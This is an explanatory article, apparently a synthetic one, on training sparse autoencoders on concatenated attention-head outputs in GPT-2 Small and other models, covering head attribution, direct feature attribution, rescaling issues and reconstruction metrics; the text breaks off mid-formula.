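# Sparse autoencoders on concatenated attention-head outputs

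## Attention heads, their outputs and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an activation, a vector of numbers inside a larger network, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network carries out, use SAEs to split the activations of language models into parts that a person can read. Some SAEs are trained on the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each attention layer carries information from earlier words to later ones through several parallel units called attention heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end. They did this partly because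 many heads do several unrelated jobs, so listing one role for each head describes a layer poorly.

### One token through an attention layer

Most of this research concerns GPT-2 Small, a language model of about 100 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it.

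Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and follow the last token, "cat", through one head. The head multiplies the residual stream at "cat" by a matrix W_Q, which gives a query. It multiplies the residual stream at each position so far by a matrix W_K, which gives one key per position. The dot product of the query with a key is the score of that position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights A that sum to one. A third matrix, W_V, turns the residual stream at each position into a value vector v. The head then averages the value vectors, using the attention weights:

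z = A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + … + Aₙvₙ

If the head puts a weight of 0.9 on "sat" and 0.1 on the first "The", then z is nine tenths the value vector of "sat" plus one tenth that of "The". In GPT-2 Small each z holds 64 numbers. The layer joins the z vectors of its 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, the concatenated z, and multiplies it by the output projection matrix W_O. It then adds the product to the residual stream at "cat", where later layers can use it.

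Attention heads contribute separately to the layer's output, even though their z vectors are concatenated first. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits W_O into one block per head and shows that the layer's output is the sum of each head's z multiplied by its own block. The summed contributions share the same dimensions, but each head has its own 64 dimensions in the concatenated z, so researchers can trace the features of an SAE trained there back to individual heads.

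The same authors split each head into two halves. W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which affects only the attention weights and so determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a token it attends to. This separation causes the model to make errors. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". It must then also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in", because the OV circuit's output for "keep" is the same whichever later token attends to it.

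The separation lets researchers run the model, record the attention weights, and hold them fixed. z is then a linear function of the value vectors, so it splits exactly into one contribution per source token. Because this split takes the weights as given, it doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

### Heads with known roles

Before anyone trained SAEs on attention layers, researchers had given names to a number of recurring kinds of head. Six of them matter here:

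- An **induction head** attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predicts that it will follow again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" it raises the probability of "sat".
- A **previous-token head** attends one position back. At "sat" it copies information about "cat".
- A **duplicate-token head** attends from a token to an earlier copy of the same token. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John" it links the second "John" to the first.
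- A **name-mover head** copies a name from the context into the prediction. If the last sentence goes on "gave a drink to", it raises "Mary".
- A **successor head** moves a token one step along an ordered series, from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "1" to "2".
- A **copy-suppression head** lowers the probability of a token that earlier layers already predict and that stands in the context. After "All's fair in love and" it pushes down "love", which leaves more room for "war".

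*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that induction takes two heads in different layers. At the first "sat", a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends to "cat" and writes information about it into the residual stream. The induction head, in the later layer, computes its keys from the residual stream, so its key at "sat" reflects the token before it. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches the keys of positions that follow a "cat". The head therefore attends to "sat", and its OV circuit copies "sat" into the prediction. A one-layer model cannot do this, since the induction head needs the earlier head's output. The procedure does not depend on what the tokens are, and induction heads do continue repeated sequences of random tokens.

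The two-head account is somewhat oversimplified. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested a very similar hypothesis in a small model and found that it explained only 35% of the relevant loss, while a slightly more general hypothesis explained 89%. The induction heads in that model also used information from paths other than the previous-token heads and the token embeddings.

Duplicate-token and name-mover heads feature in the best-known study of a single task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they call indirect object identification. They traced the answer to 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads, helped by induction heads, register that "John" has occurred twice. A further group, the S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John"),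 passes this on to the final position and steers the name-mover heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary". The evidence for the last step is strong. When Wang and colleagues applied the OV matrix of a name-mover head to a name, that name came out among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Their grouping remains a point of reference. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces it with heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 as the duplicate-token heads and 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the name movers. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.)

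However, naming a head after its role in one task can mislead. Wang and colleagues also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lowered the model's score for the correct name, and called them negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, then studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it suppresses copying of nearly any token, not just names. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. That is an unusually complete account of one head, though it leaves almost a quarter of the effect unexplained. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and they describe these heads as also doing other tasks.

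### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit with several unrelated roles is polysemantic. The standard examples are neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We can infer very little about the input from knowing that such a neuron is active, and the same is true of an attention head with several roles.

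One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features directions that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features interfere, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions, since rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere.

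Polysemanticity can arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model can predict the token with certainty there but must split its probability among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though the example involves no superposition. For the same reason, finding a head with many roles is not enough to establish attention superposition, the hypothesis that a layer performs more distinct attention operations than it has heads and spreads them across its heads.

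### The sparse autoencoder

If a network adds up a few active features out of a very large stock, then it should be possible to recover them by looking for a large set of directions of which only a few are needed for any one activation. An SAE does this approximately. Bricken and colleagues used a design with two steps, and Kissane and colleagues followed it closely. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each latent, the SAE's basic unit (many papers say "feature"):

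fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the encoder vector of latent i, b and cᵢ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a latent can be entirely off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are on:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each decoder vector dᵢ is a unit vector in activation space. For SAEs on attention layers, x is the concatenated z of one layer at one token. An SAE usually has many more latents than x has dimensions. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons.

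Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with total latent activity and is scaled by λ. With λ near zero, the SAE reconstructs well but may use hundreds of latents at once, too many for anyone to interpret. With a large λ, only a handful are active, but the reconstruction is less accurate. The decoder vectors have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate. Neither term measures how the language model later uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the model's predictions can then serve as a separate check on its meaning.

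Two numbers describe where an SAE has ended up in this trade. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Loss recovered measures how well the language model works when the reconstruction x̂ takes the place of the real activation:

1 − (loss with the SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss" here is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the layer's original activation, 4.0 when zeros replace it, and 3.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces it. Zeros raise the loss by 1.0, and the SAE recovers 80% of that increase. A perfect reconstruction would score 100%, and an SAE that always output zeros would score 0%.

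Ablation removes a component to see what changes. The simplest form replaces the component's activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on the component's usual output, and preferred mean ablation, which substitutes an average over other inputs. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. Either kind of ablation can understate a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads, "backup" heads started to copy the name instead. McDougall and colleagues add that copy-suppression heads also compensate, because they have nothing left to suppress once the copying stops. These heads account for 39% of the compensation in this task.

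### The first studies

Researchers applied SAEs to attention layers last. In the autumn of 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied them to the neurons of a one-layer transformer, while Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In January 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda reported the first results on concatenated z, from the second layer of a two-layer model. A few weeks later, in *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, with latents that matched most of the attention mechanisms already known in that model.

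Krzyzanowski posted *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs* on 6 March 2024 under the username robertzk. The post surveys all 144 heads by examining the latents most attributable to each. That June, Conmy (2024) collected these reports and a fourth, on circuit analysis, into a sequence called *Attention Output SAEs*. The paper by Kissane and colleagues appeared the same month, with Joseph Bloom as an additional author. It included an SAE for one layer of Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model. By then, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had built on an early draft of the paper and trained attention-output SAEs on models with up to seven billion parameters.

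## Training the dictionary and tracing latents to heads

An SAE never reconstructs concatenated z perfectly, so Kissane and colleagues add an error term ε to the reconstruction for whatever the SAE missed:

z_cat = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + ε

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder vector. The equation is exact because the error ε is defined as the remainder. A researcher can therefore replace the original activation in a running model with the sum of these parts, then delete a single latent while leaving everything else, including the error, unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, each dᵢ consists of 12 slices of 64 numbers, one slice per head.

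### The training recipe

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on three models, with slightly different settings for each:

| | Two-layer model | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of concatenated z | 512 | 768 | 2,048 |
| Latents | 16,384 | 24,576 (49,152 in layers 5 and 7) | 16,384 |
| Training text | 80% web text, 20% code | OpenWebText | FineWeb |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | about 0.001 | 0.00005 |
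| Resampling of dead latents | yes | yes | no |

They ran the language model on sequences of 128 tokens and collected its activations in a buffer. They shuffled the buffer to vary each training batch, because neighbouring tokens give similar activations. They trained each SAE on hundreds of millions to billions of activations, which took one night on a single GPU.

The dictionaries for the two smaller models mostly have 32 latents per dimension of z, and even that may be too few. In the two-layer model, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, 2024) found hundreds of latents that each predict one particular token by induction. If each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary has such a latent, a dictionary needs that many latents for induction alone, plus more for other families of the same kind.

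Some latents die, meaning that they stop activating on any input. They then receive no gradient, so training can't bring them back. The researchers therefore used resampling, which restarts dead latents with new weights. For the two-layer model, they did this four times, 50,000 steps apart. Each time, they took the latents that had almost never fired in the last 25,000 steps, gave them random weights and reset the optimiser's state for those weights. Even so, about 24% of the latents were dead. For GPT-2 Small, they used the method of Bricken and colleagues, which restarts a dead latent in the direction of an input that the SAE currently reconstructs badly. They also added a periodic learning-rate warm-up, described in *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*. After each resampling, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its usual value and climbed back over 1,000 steps.

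The Gemma-2B SAE used a newer loss from Anthropic that multiplies each latent's L1 penalty by the length of its decoder vector, so the decoder vectors don't have to be kept at unit length.

### Where in the layer to train

The main alternatives to training an SAE on concatenated z are to train a separate SAE on each head's z, or a single SAE on the layer's output after W_O.

Training one SAE per head avoids the attribution problem, since each latent belongs to a single head from the start. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) used this approach in GPT-2 Small, with 2,048 latents per head. Twelve of these SAEs, one for each head in a layer, have 24,576 latents in total, the same number as most of the layer-wide SAEs. Their encoders have about 1.6 million weights in total, compared with 18.9 million for a layer-wide SAE, because each latent takes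 64 inputs instead of 768.

Training a separate SAE on each head has a disadvantage when several heads produce one feature together, which is why Kissane and colleagues say they join the heads. Suppose a feature is spread evenly over four heads and has activation 1. An SAE on concatenated z can represent it with one latent, whose decoder vector has norm 0.5 in each of the four slices. The L1 penalty is then 1. Separate SAEs need four latents, each with activation 0.5, so the total penalty is 2 and L0 rises by four instead of one. Researchers must also notice that the four latents belong together.

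Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, measured this trade-off in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a later activation from an earlier one, in this case the layer's output from its heads' outputs. They compared a transcoder that had a separate encoder for each head with one that had a single encoder over all the heads, using the same number of latents and the same number active at once. The joint encoder left 17–23% less of the variance unexplained, but its latents were spread almost evenly across heads. The top head's share was only 0.10 to 0.14, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for a perfectly even spread. Liu and colleagues conclude that assigning such latents to heads is ill-posed.

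This mixing made one of their two scores less accurate at ranking heads by how much each one makes CLIP read misleading text in an image when it should be recognising the object. The affected score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. In the smaller model, its rank correlation with the true effects of the heads was 0.71 with separate encoders and 0.49 with the joint one. In the larger model, it fell from 0.40 to 0.12. The other score measures how strongly a latent depends on the parts of the image that contain text, and it ranked heads about equally well with either encoder.

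The result may not hold for GPT-2 Small, because the experiment used image models and had 128 latents active at a time, compared with about 20 or fewer in most of the GPT-2 Small SAEs. Many latents in GPT-2 Small draw heavily on one head, though others draw on many. The experiment shows that training on concatenated z makes head attribution possible but doesn't guarantee that the attribution will be informative.

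The other main alternative is to train after the output projection. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) did so for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, again with 24,576 latents per layer. The advantage is that the decoder vectors then lie in the same space as the residual stream, so one can compare them directly with what later layers read. But W_O has already added the heads together, and the decoder vectors no longer have a slice for each head. (If W_O is invertible, one could multiply by its inverse to get slices back, but this would magnify small errors in any direction that W_O shrinks.)

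A latent trained after the projection can still be traced to the heads that activated it. The dot product of its encoder vector u with the layer's output is a sum of one term per head, u · W_O¹z₁ + u · W_O²z₂ + …, where W_Oʰ is the block of W_O that belongs to head h. One needs concatenated z only to tell which heads' outputs the latent's decoder vector reconstructs.

Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features on either side of W_O, since the map between the two is linear. That is plausible for which features exist, but the two SAEs minimise different errors. If e is the difference between z and its reconstruction, the error is ‖e‖² before the projection and ‖W_O e‖² after it. For example, if W_O doubles one direction and shrinks another to a tenth, a mistake of size 1 in either direction adds 1 to the error before the projection. After it, the first mistake adds 4 and the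 second adds 0.01. An SAE on z may therefore use latents on detail that hardly reaches the residual stream. An SAE trained after the projection gains little by doing this, but its inputs vary mostly along a limited number of dimensions, which causes other difficulties. The L1 penalty also changes, because W_O stretches or shrinks the features themselves. The transcoders of Liu and colleagues are a compromise that takes the head outputs before the projection as input and measures the error after it.

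*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) instead trains a single dictionary on the contributions of all heads as separate examples. Each example is one head's output after multiplication by its block of W_O, a vector as long as the residual stream. All heads then share one set of latents, which makes them easier to compare, but like an SAE per head, this dictionary cannot represent a feature that exists only in the sum of several heads' contributions.

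### From a latent to heads

Kissane and colleagues use two methods to connect a latent with heads. One looks only at weights and the other at activations, and they can disagree badly. A toy layer with two heads of width 2 is enough to see how. Its concatenated z has four numbers, and a bar marks the boundary between the heads. One latent has these vectors:

decoder d = [0.6, 0 | 0, 0.8]

encoder w = [1, 0 | 0, 0.5]

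The **head attribution score** uses the decoder. Cut dᵢ into one slice per head, take the norm of each slice, and divide by the sum of the norms:

hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + …)

The toy latent has slices of norm 0.6 and 0.8, so its scores are 0.6/1.4 = 0.43 for head 1 and 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 for head 2. Scores are never negative and add up to one. In a layer of 12 heads, a latent with equal slice norms would score 0.083 for each head, and some real latents come close. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists one from layer 2 of GPT-2 Small whose 12 scores all lie between 0.07 and 0.09. The scores can be computed quickly for every latent in a dictionary because they require no text and no run of the model. Kissane and colleagues call the score a proxy for how strongly each head writes the feature.

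**Direct feature attribution** (DFA) uses the encoder and a particular input. Before the ReLU, the activation of a latent is the dot product of w with concatenated z, plus a constant from the biases. A dot product of joined vectors is the sum of the dot products of their pieces:

w · z_cat = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + …

Each term is the contribution of one head. For example, if z₁ = (2, 1) and z₂ = (0.5, 0.4) on some token, and we ignore the biases, head 1 contributes 1 × 2 = 2.0 and head 2 contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The activation is 2.2, and head 1 accounts for 91% of it, even though the head attribution score ranks head 2 higher.

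Both numbers are correct. The score measures what the latent adds to each head's part of the reconstruction whenever it is active, and DFA measures what made it active on this token. They can give different results if the encoder and decoder weight the heads differently, or if one head has larger outputs. The encoder and decoder have some reason to differ, since an encoder vector must also avoid responding to the many other features present in z.

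This kind of disagreement appeared in the first SAE the researchers trained, for a latent that is active in questions beginning with "Which". DFA identified head 5 of the layer as important to the latent, but the decoder weights did not. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* calls this an anomaly that its authors don't fully understand. The toy latent shows that such a disagreement can occur without any error, but it doesn't show which of the possible causes produced this one.

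DFA divides a latent's value before the ReLU among the heads. The authors explained this in reply to a reader of the same post, who raised the fair objection that the ReLU is not linear, so its output can't be divided directly. For an active latent, the values before and after the ReLU are equal. For an inactive one, DFA can still be used to identify which heads pushed the sum below zero.

Percentages can mislead here because a head's contribution to a latent can be negative. To summarise a latent over millions of tokens, the paper sums the squares of each head's contributions and divides by the total sum of squares for all heads. It calls the result the fraction of variance explained. Suppose head 1 always contributes 3 and head 2 always contributes −2. The activation is 1, and head 2's share is 4/13, or 31%, even though it only ever reduces the activation. A high share means that a head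 has a large effect on the latent, which may be to increase or reduce its activation.

### From a latent to source tokens

DFA can go one step further back. Each z is an attention-weighted sum of value vectors, so the contribution of head h splits again into one term per source token t:

wₕ · zₕ = Aₕ₁(wₕ · vₕ₁) + Aₕ₂(wₕ · vₕ₂) + …

Head 1 in the toy layer might attend to two source tokens with weights 0.9 and 0.1, whose value vectors are (2.2, 1) and (0.2, 1). The weighted sum of these vectors is head 1's output, (2, 1). The first token contributes 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98 to the latent and the second contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The second token gets a tenth of the attention but supplies only a hundredth of head 1's contribution, because its value vector has only a small component in the direction the latent reads. DFA shows this difference, while a plot of attention weights would show only where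 the head attended.

Summing each source token's terms over all heads gives DFA by source position. Kissane and colleagues' latent dashboards show these values beside the text, so readers can see where a latent is active and which earlier tokens contributed to its activation.

Explaining why the head attended to those tokens requires a separate analysis of queries and keys, such as the "QK attribution" that Anthropic researchers described in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025.

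### Rescaling a head

Unlike DFA, the head attribution score has the weakness of depending on the scale of a head's z, which the model's behaviour does not determine. If we double the value weights of head 1 and halve its block of W_O, every value vector of the head doubles, so z₁ doubles, and the halved output weights cancel the change. The layer still adds the same vector to the residual stream on every input, so the original and rescaled models compute the same function.

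The SAE has to follow the change. Its input is now (4, 2 | 0.5, 0.4). To reconstruct the same feature, the first slice of the decoder must double, and to give the same activation, the first slice of the encoder must halve. The equivalent latent looks like this:

| | Original | Head 1 rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| z | [2, 1 \| 0.5, 0.4] | [4, 2 \| 0.5, 0.4] |
| Encoder | [1, 0 \| 0, 0.5] | [0.5, 0 \| 0, 0.5] |
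| Decoder | [0.6, 0 \| 0, 0.8] | [1.2, 0 \| 0, 0.8] |
| DFA by head | 2.0 and 0.2 | 2.0 and 0.2 |
| DFA by source token (head 1) | 1.98 and 0.02 | 1.98 and 0.02 |
| Head attribution scores | 0.43 and 0.57 | 0.60 and 0.40 |

The new decoder vector has a length of about 1.44. Shrinking it to length one and multiplying the encoder by 1.44 to compensate changes neither the scores nor the DFA shares. So the latent's main head has changed from head 2 to head 1, even though the model behaves identically. With a factor c in place of 2, head 1 scores 0.6c / (0.6c + 0.8), which can be anywhere between zero and one.

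Multiplying a head's value weights by any invertible matrix M and its output weights by the inverse of M leaves the head's contribution to the residual stream unchanged. Doubling one and halving the other is the simplest case. This works because W_V and W_O always act together as a product, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed in 2021. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) states the same freedom for queries and keys, where changing one by M and compensating in the other leaves all attention scores the same.

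A simple fix is to measure each slice after the output projection, replacing ‖dₕ‖ with ‖W_Oʰ dₕ‖, the length of what the slice would add to the residual stream. Under the rescaling, dₕ becomes M dₕ and W_Oʰ becomes W_Oʰ M⁻¹, so the changes cancel in the product. In the toy case, the decoder slice doubles and the output weights halve, so the norm doesn't change. This version still depends only on weights and needs one extra matrix multiplication per head. But if two heads write in opposite directions, both get a large norm even though their sum is small.

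This dependence on scale probably matters less for published results than the toy case suggests. Models are often trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. For a given head, the penalty is smallest when W_V and W_O have equal norm, which discourages extreme scales. Rankings are also less sensitive to scale than the scores themselves. Doubling head 1 doubled the odds in the toy case, from 0.43 to 0.57 up to 0.60 to 0.40, and it would do the same for every other latent in the layer, so sorting latents by their score for head 1 would give the same order. The order can change if the other heads have different scales from one another, or if M stretches some directions more than others. Even when the order stays the same, rescaling can change which latents pass a fixed threshold, such as a score of at least 0.6.

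An SAE trained from scratch on the rescaled model might not learn the equivalent latent in the right-hand column. Errors in reconstructing head 1's output would count four times as much as before, so training might well produce a different dictionary.

In many newer models, several heads share the same value vectors (grouped-query attention), so doubling the values of head 1 also doubles them for the other heads in its group. A uniform doubling multiplies every decoder slice in the group by two, which keeps those heads' scores in the same proportion and shifts only comparisons between groups. In Gemma-2B, all eight heads of a layer share a single set of values, so a uniform rescaling doesn't change the scores.

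An uneven rescaling still changes the scores. If the two toy heads share their values and only the first coordinate is doubled, the decoder slice of head 1 goes from (0.6, 0) to (1.2, 0), that of head 2 stays at (0, 0.8), and the scores are again 0.60 and 0.40. Sharing values therefore limits which rescalings can change the scores, but doesn't rule them all out. DFA and the norm after the projection are still unaffected, for the same reason as before.

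### Recursive attribution

DFA by source token ends at a value vector, which the head computed from the residual stream at that token. Earlier layers wrote that residual stream, so one can go on. Kissane and colleagues call the procedure recursive DFA. It needs a second set of SAEs, trained on the residual stream by Joseph Bloom, and it holds fixed both the attention weights and the scaling factors of LayerNorm, the step that normalises the residual stream before each layer reads it. With these fixed, every step is linear:

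1. Choose an attention latent that is active at some position, the destination.
2. Split its activation by source token, and choose a source that contributes a lot.
3. Write the residual stream at that source as a sum of residual-stream latents, a bias and an error term, and compute how much each contributes through the value weights.
4. Choose one of these residual-stream latents and split its own activation among the components that wrote to the residual stream earlier: the token and position embeddings, each attention layer, and each MLP (the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers).
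5. Split the contribution of an earlier attention layer into that layer's own attention latents.
6. Take one of those latents, treat the source token as the new destination, and return to step 1.

They demonstrate it on the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The strongest attention latent in layer 10 at the last token gets 0.52 of its activation from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave", while the marker at the start of the text subtracts 0.27. One of the residual-stream latents at "is", which contributes 0.06, was written partly by the attention layer in layer 2, where an attention latent is active on words that directly follow "Dave". So layer 2 copies information about "Dave" to "is", and layer 10 moves it from "is" to the last token. An ordinary DFA plot would have traced the activation only as far as "is", without showing why that token matters.

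The path from "Dave" through "is" accounts for a small part of why the latent in layer 10 was active, although the arithmetic is exact at each step. The residual-stream latent on this path supplies 0.06 of the 0.52 that comes from "is", while the error term, the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, supplies 0.13, more than any single latent. The largest contribution to that residual-stream latent is 3.14 from the MLP in layer 5, compared with 2.61 from the attention layer in layer 2. Recursive DFA can't continue through an MLP because the MLP's activation function isn't linear, and the tool that the researchers released follows only paths from attention layer to attention layer. Within layer 2, more than half of the 2.61 comes from the bias and the error term.

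This affects shorter traces less. For "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", the tool starts from an attention latent in layer 3 at "She" and needs only steps 1 to 3. The source is "anda", the second piece of "Amanda", and the residual-stream latents there include one for names that end in "anda" and one for "Amanda". Each further step adds another SAE's reconstruction error, so how far one can usefully trace a latent depends on how good the dictionaries are.

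## Measurements of reconstruction and interpretability

Before anyone can use these dictionaries to study heads, the reconstruction must preserve most of what the layer does, and people must be able to tell what the latents respond to. Kissane and colleagues measured both for each of their 14 SAEs:

| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Latents rated interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
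| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
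| Two-layer GELU model, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

In GPT-2 Small, the SAEs use 3 to 21 latents per token and recover 76% to 99% of the loss. The share of interpretable latents ranges from 60% to 97%, with a mean of 80%. Kissane and colleagues aimed for an L0 of 20 and a loss recovered of 80%, close to what Bricken and colleagues had achieved on neurons.

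The Gemma-2B SAE recovers only 75% of the loss, even though it uses 90 latents per token. It has only a quarter as many latents per dimension of z as most of the GPT-2 Small SAEs, and the researchers trained it with a different loss function, so the low recovery may have little to do with the size of the model.

The loss figures are averages over general text, so an SAE could do worse on a particular task. The researchers therefore checked the reconstructions in layers 5 and 6 separately on the name-completion task before using them there.

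### The ratings

Two of the authors rated 30 randomly chosen live latents from each SAE, using a dashboard for each latent. The dashboard showed the 20 texts on which the latent was most active, with the source tokens that had the largest DFA, and a random selection of texts on which it was less active. It also showed the head attribution scores and the latent's approximate direct effect on the model's predictions, calculated by multiplying the decoder vector by W_O and then by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. The raters generally counted a latent as interpretable only if it followed a clear pattern in all 20 top texts and throughout the random ones.

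This standard is strict but subjective. Kissane and colleagues expected errors in both directions, because a rater can see one pattern in a latent that has several roles, or miss a pattern too abstract to spot on a dashboard. The dashboards might also have encouraged raters to look for familiar patterns. For example, a rater who sees that a latent comes mostly from a known induction head has a reason to look for induction.

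The samples are small too. In layer 8, the raters could interpret 18 of the 30 latents, which gives an exact binomial 95% interval of 41% to 77% for the true share. The ratings therefore can't show that layer 8 differs from layer 9, whose interval is 58% to 90%, though they do show that it differs from layers 0, 2 and 4. The average over the whole model is much more certain. The raters could interpret 288 of the 360 latents they saw in GPT-2 Small, which gives an interval of roughly 76% to 84%. None of these intervals accounts for errors in the raters' judgement.

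The percentages also leave out dead latents, defined here as those that never activated in 100,000 inputs. About 24% of the latents in the two-layer model were dead, so the 83% in the table corresponds to about 63% of the whole dictionary.

### Problems with loss recovered

Loss recovered compares using the SAE's output with replacing the activations with zeros, which raises the loss far more in some places in a model than in others. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, gives raw losses for Gemma-7B that show this. Here are two of its SAEs from layer 20, each with about ten active latents. The model's original loss is 2.5426.

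| | Concatenated z | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with zeros | 2.5726 | 19.5891 |
| Loss with the SAE | 2.5474 | 3.1059 |
| Increase caused by the SAE | 0.0048 | 0.5633 |
| Loss recovered | 84.0% | 96.7% |

The residual-stream SAE recovers a higher percentage of the loss, but it increases the model's loss by more than 100 times as much. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed up to that layer, so almost any reconstruction recovers most of the loss. Zeroing one attention layer raises the loss by only 0.03. The effect of zeroing can also differ between layers of the same kind, so the 99% for layer 0 of GPT-2 Small and the 76% for layer 8 aren't directly comparable.

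Both groups therefore recommend reporting the raw change in loss. This lets readers compare how much SAEs at different sites harm the model, but it makes SAEs on attention layers look better than they are. In the example above, replacing z with the output of an SAE that always output zeros would raise the loss by 0.03, far less than the good residual-stream SAE does. It is best to publish all three losses (original, with the SAE, and with the layer ablated) so that readers can calculate either measure.

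Zero ablation is also a poor baseline. An SAE with no active latents still outputs its bias b, which can approximate the average activation, and replacing activations with their average usually harms the model less than replacing them with zeros. Such an SAE can therefore score above 0% without detecting anything. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for this reason that mean ablation would be a better baseline.

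One of their SAEs for layer 27 of Gemma-7B had a loss recovered of 121%, which alone would suggest an excellent SAE, but its L0 rounded to 0.0. The percentage was above 100% because the model's loss was lower with the SAE (2.43) than without it (2.54). The researchers found that their text differed from Gemma's training data, and that replacing z in layer 27 with its average improved the model's predictions on this text.

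None of this affects comparisons between SAEs at the same site in the same model, because the change in loss and the loss recovered always rank them in the same order.

### Larger models

The main aim of Rajamanoharan and colleagues was to fix a flaw in the L1 penalty, which makes an SAE underestimate how active its latents are. Suppose that only one latent is on, and that the correct activation is a. The SAE chooses an activation f that minimises

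(a − f)² + λf

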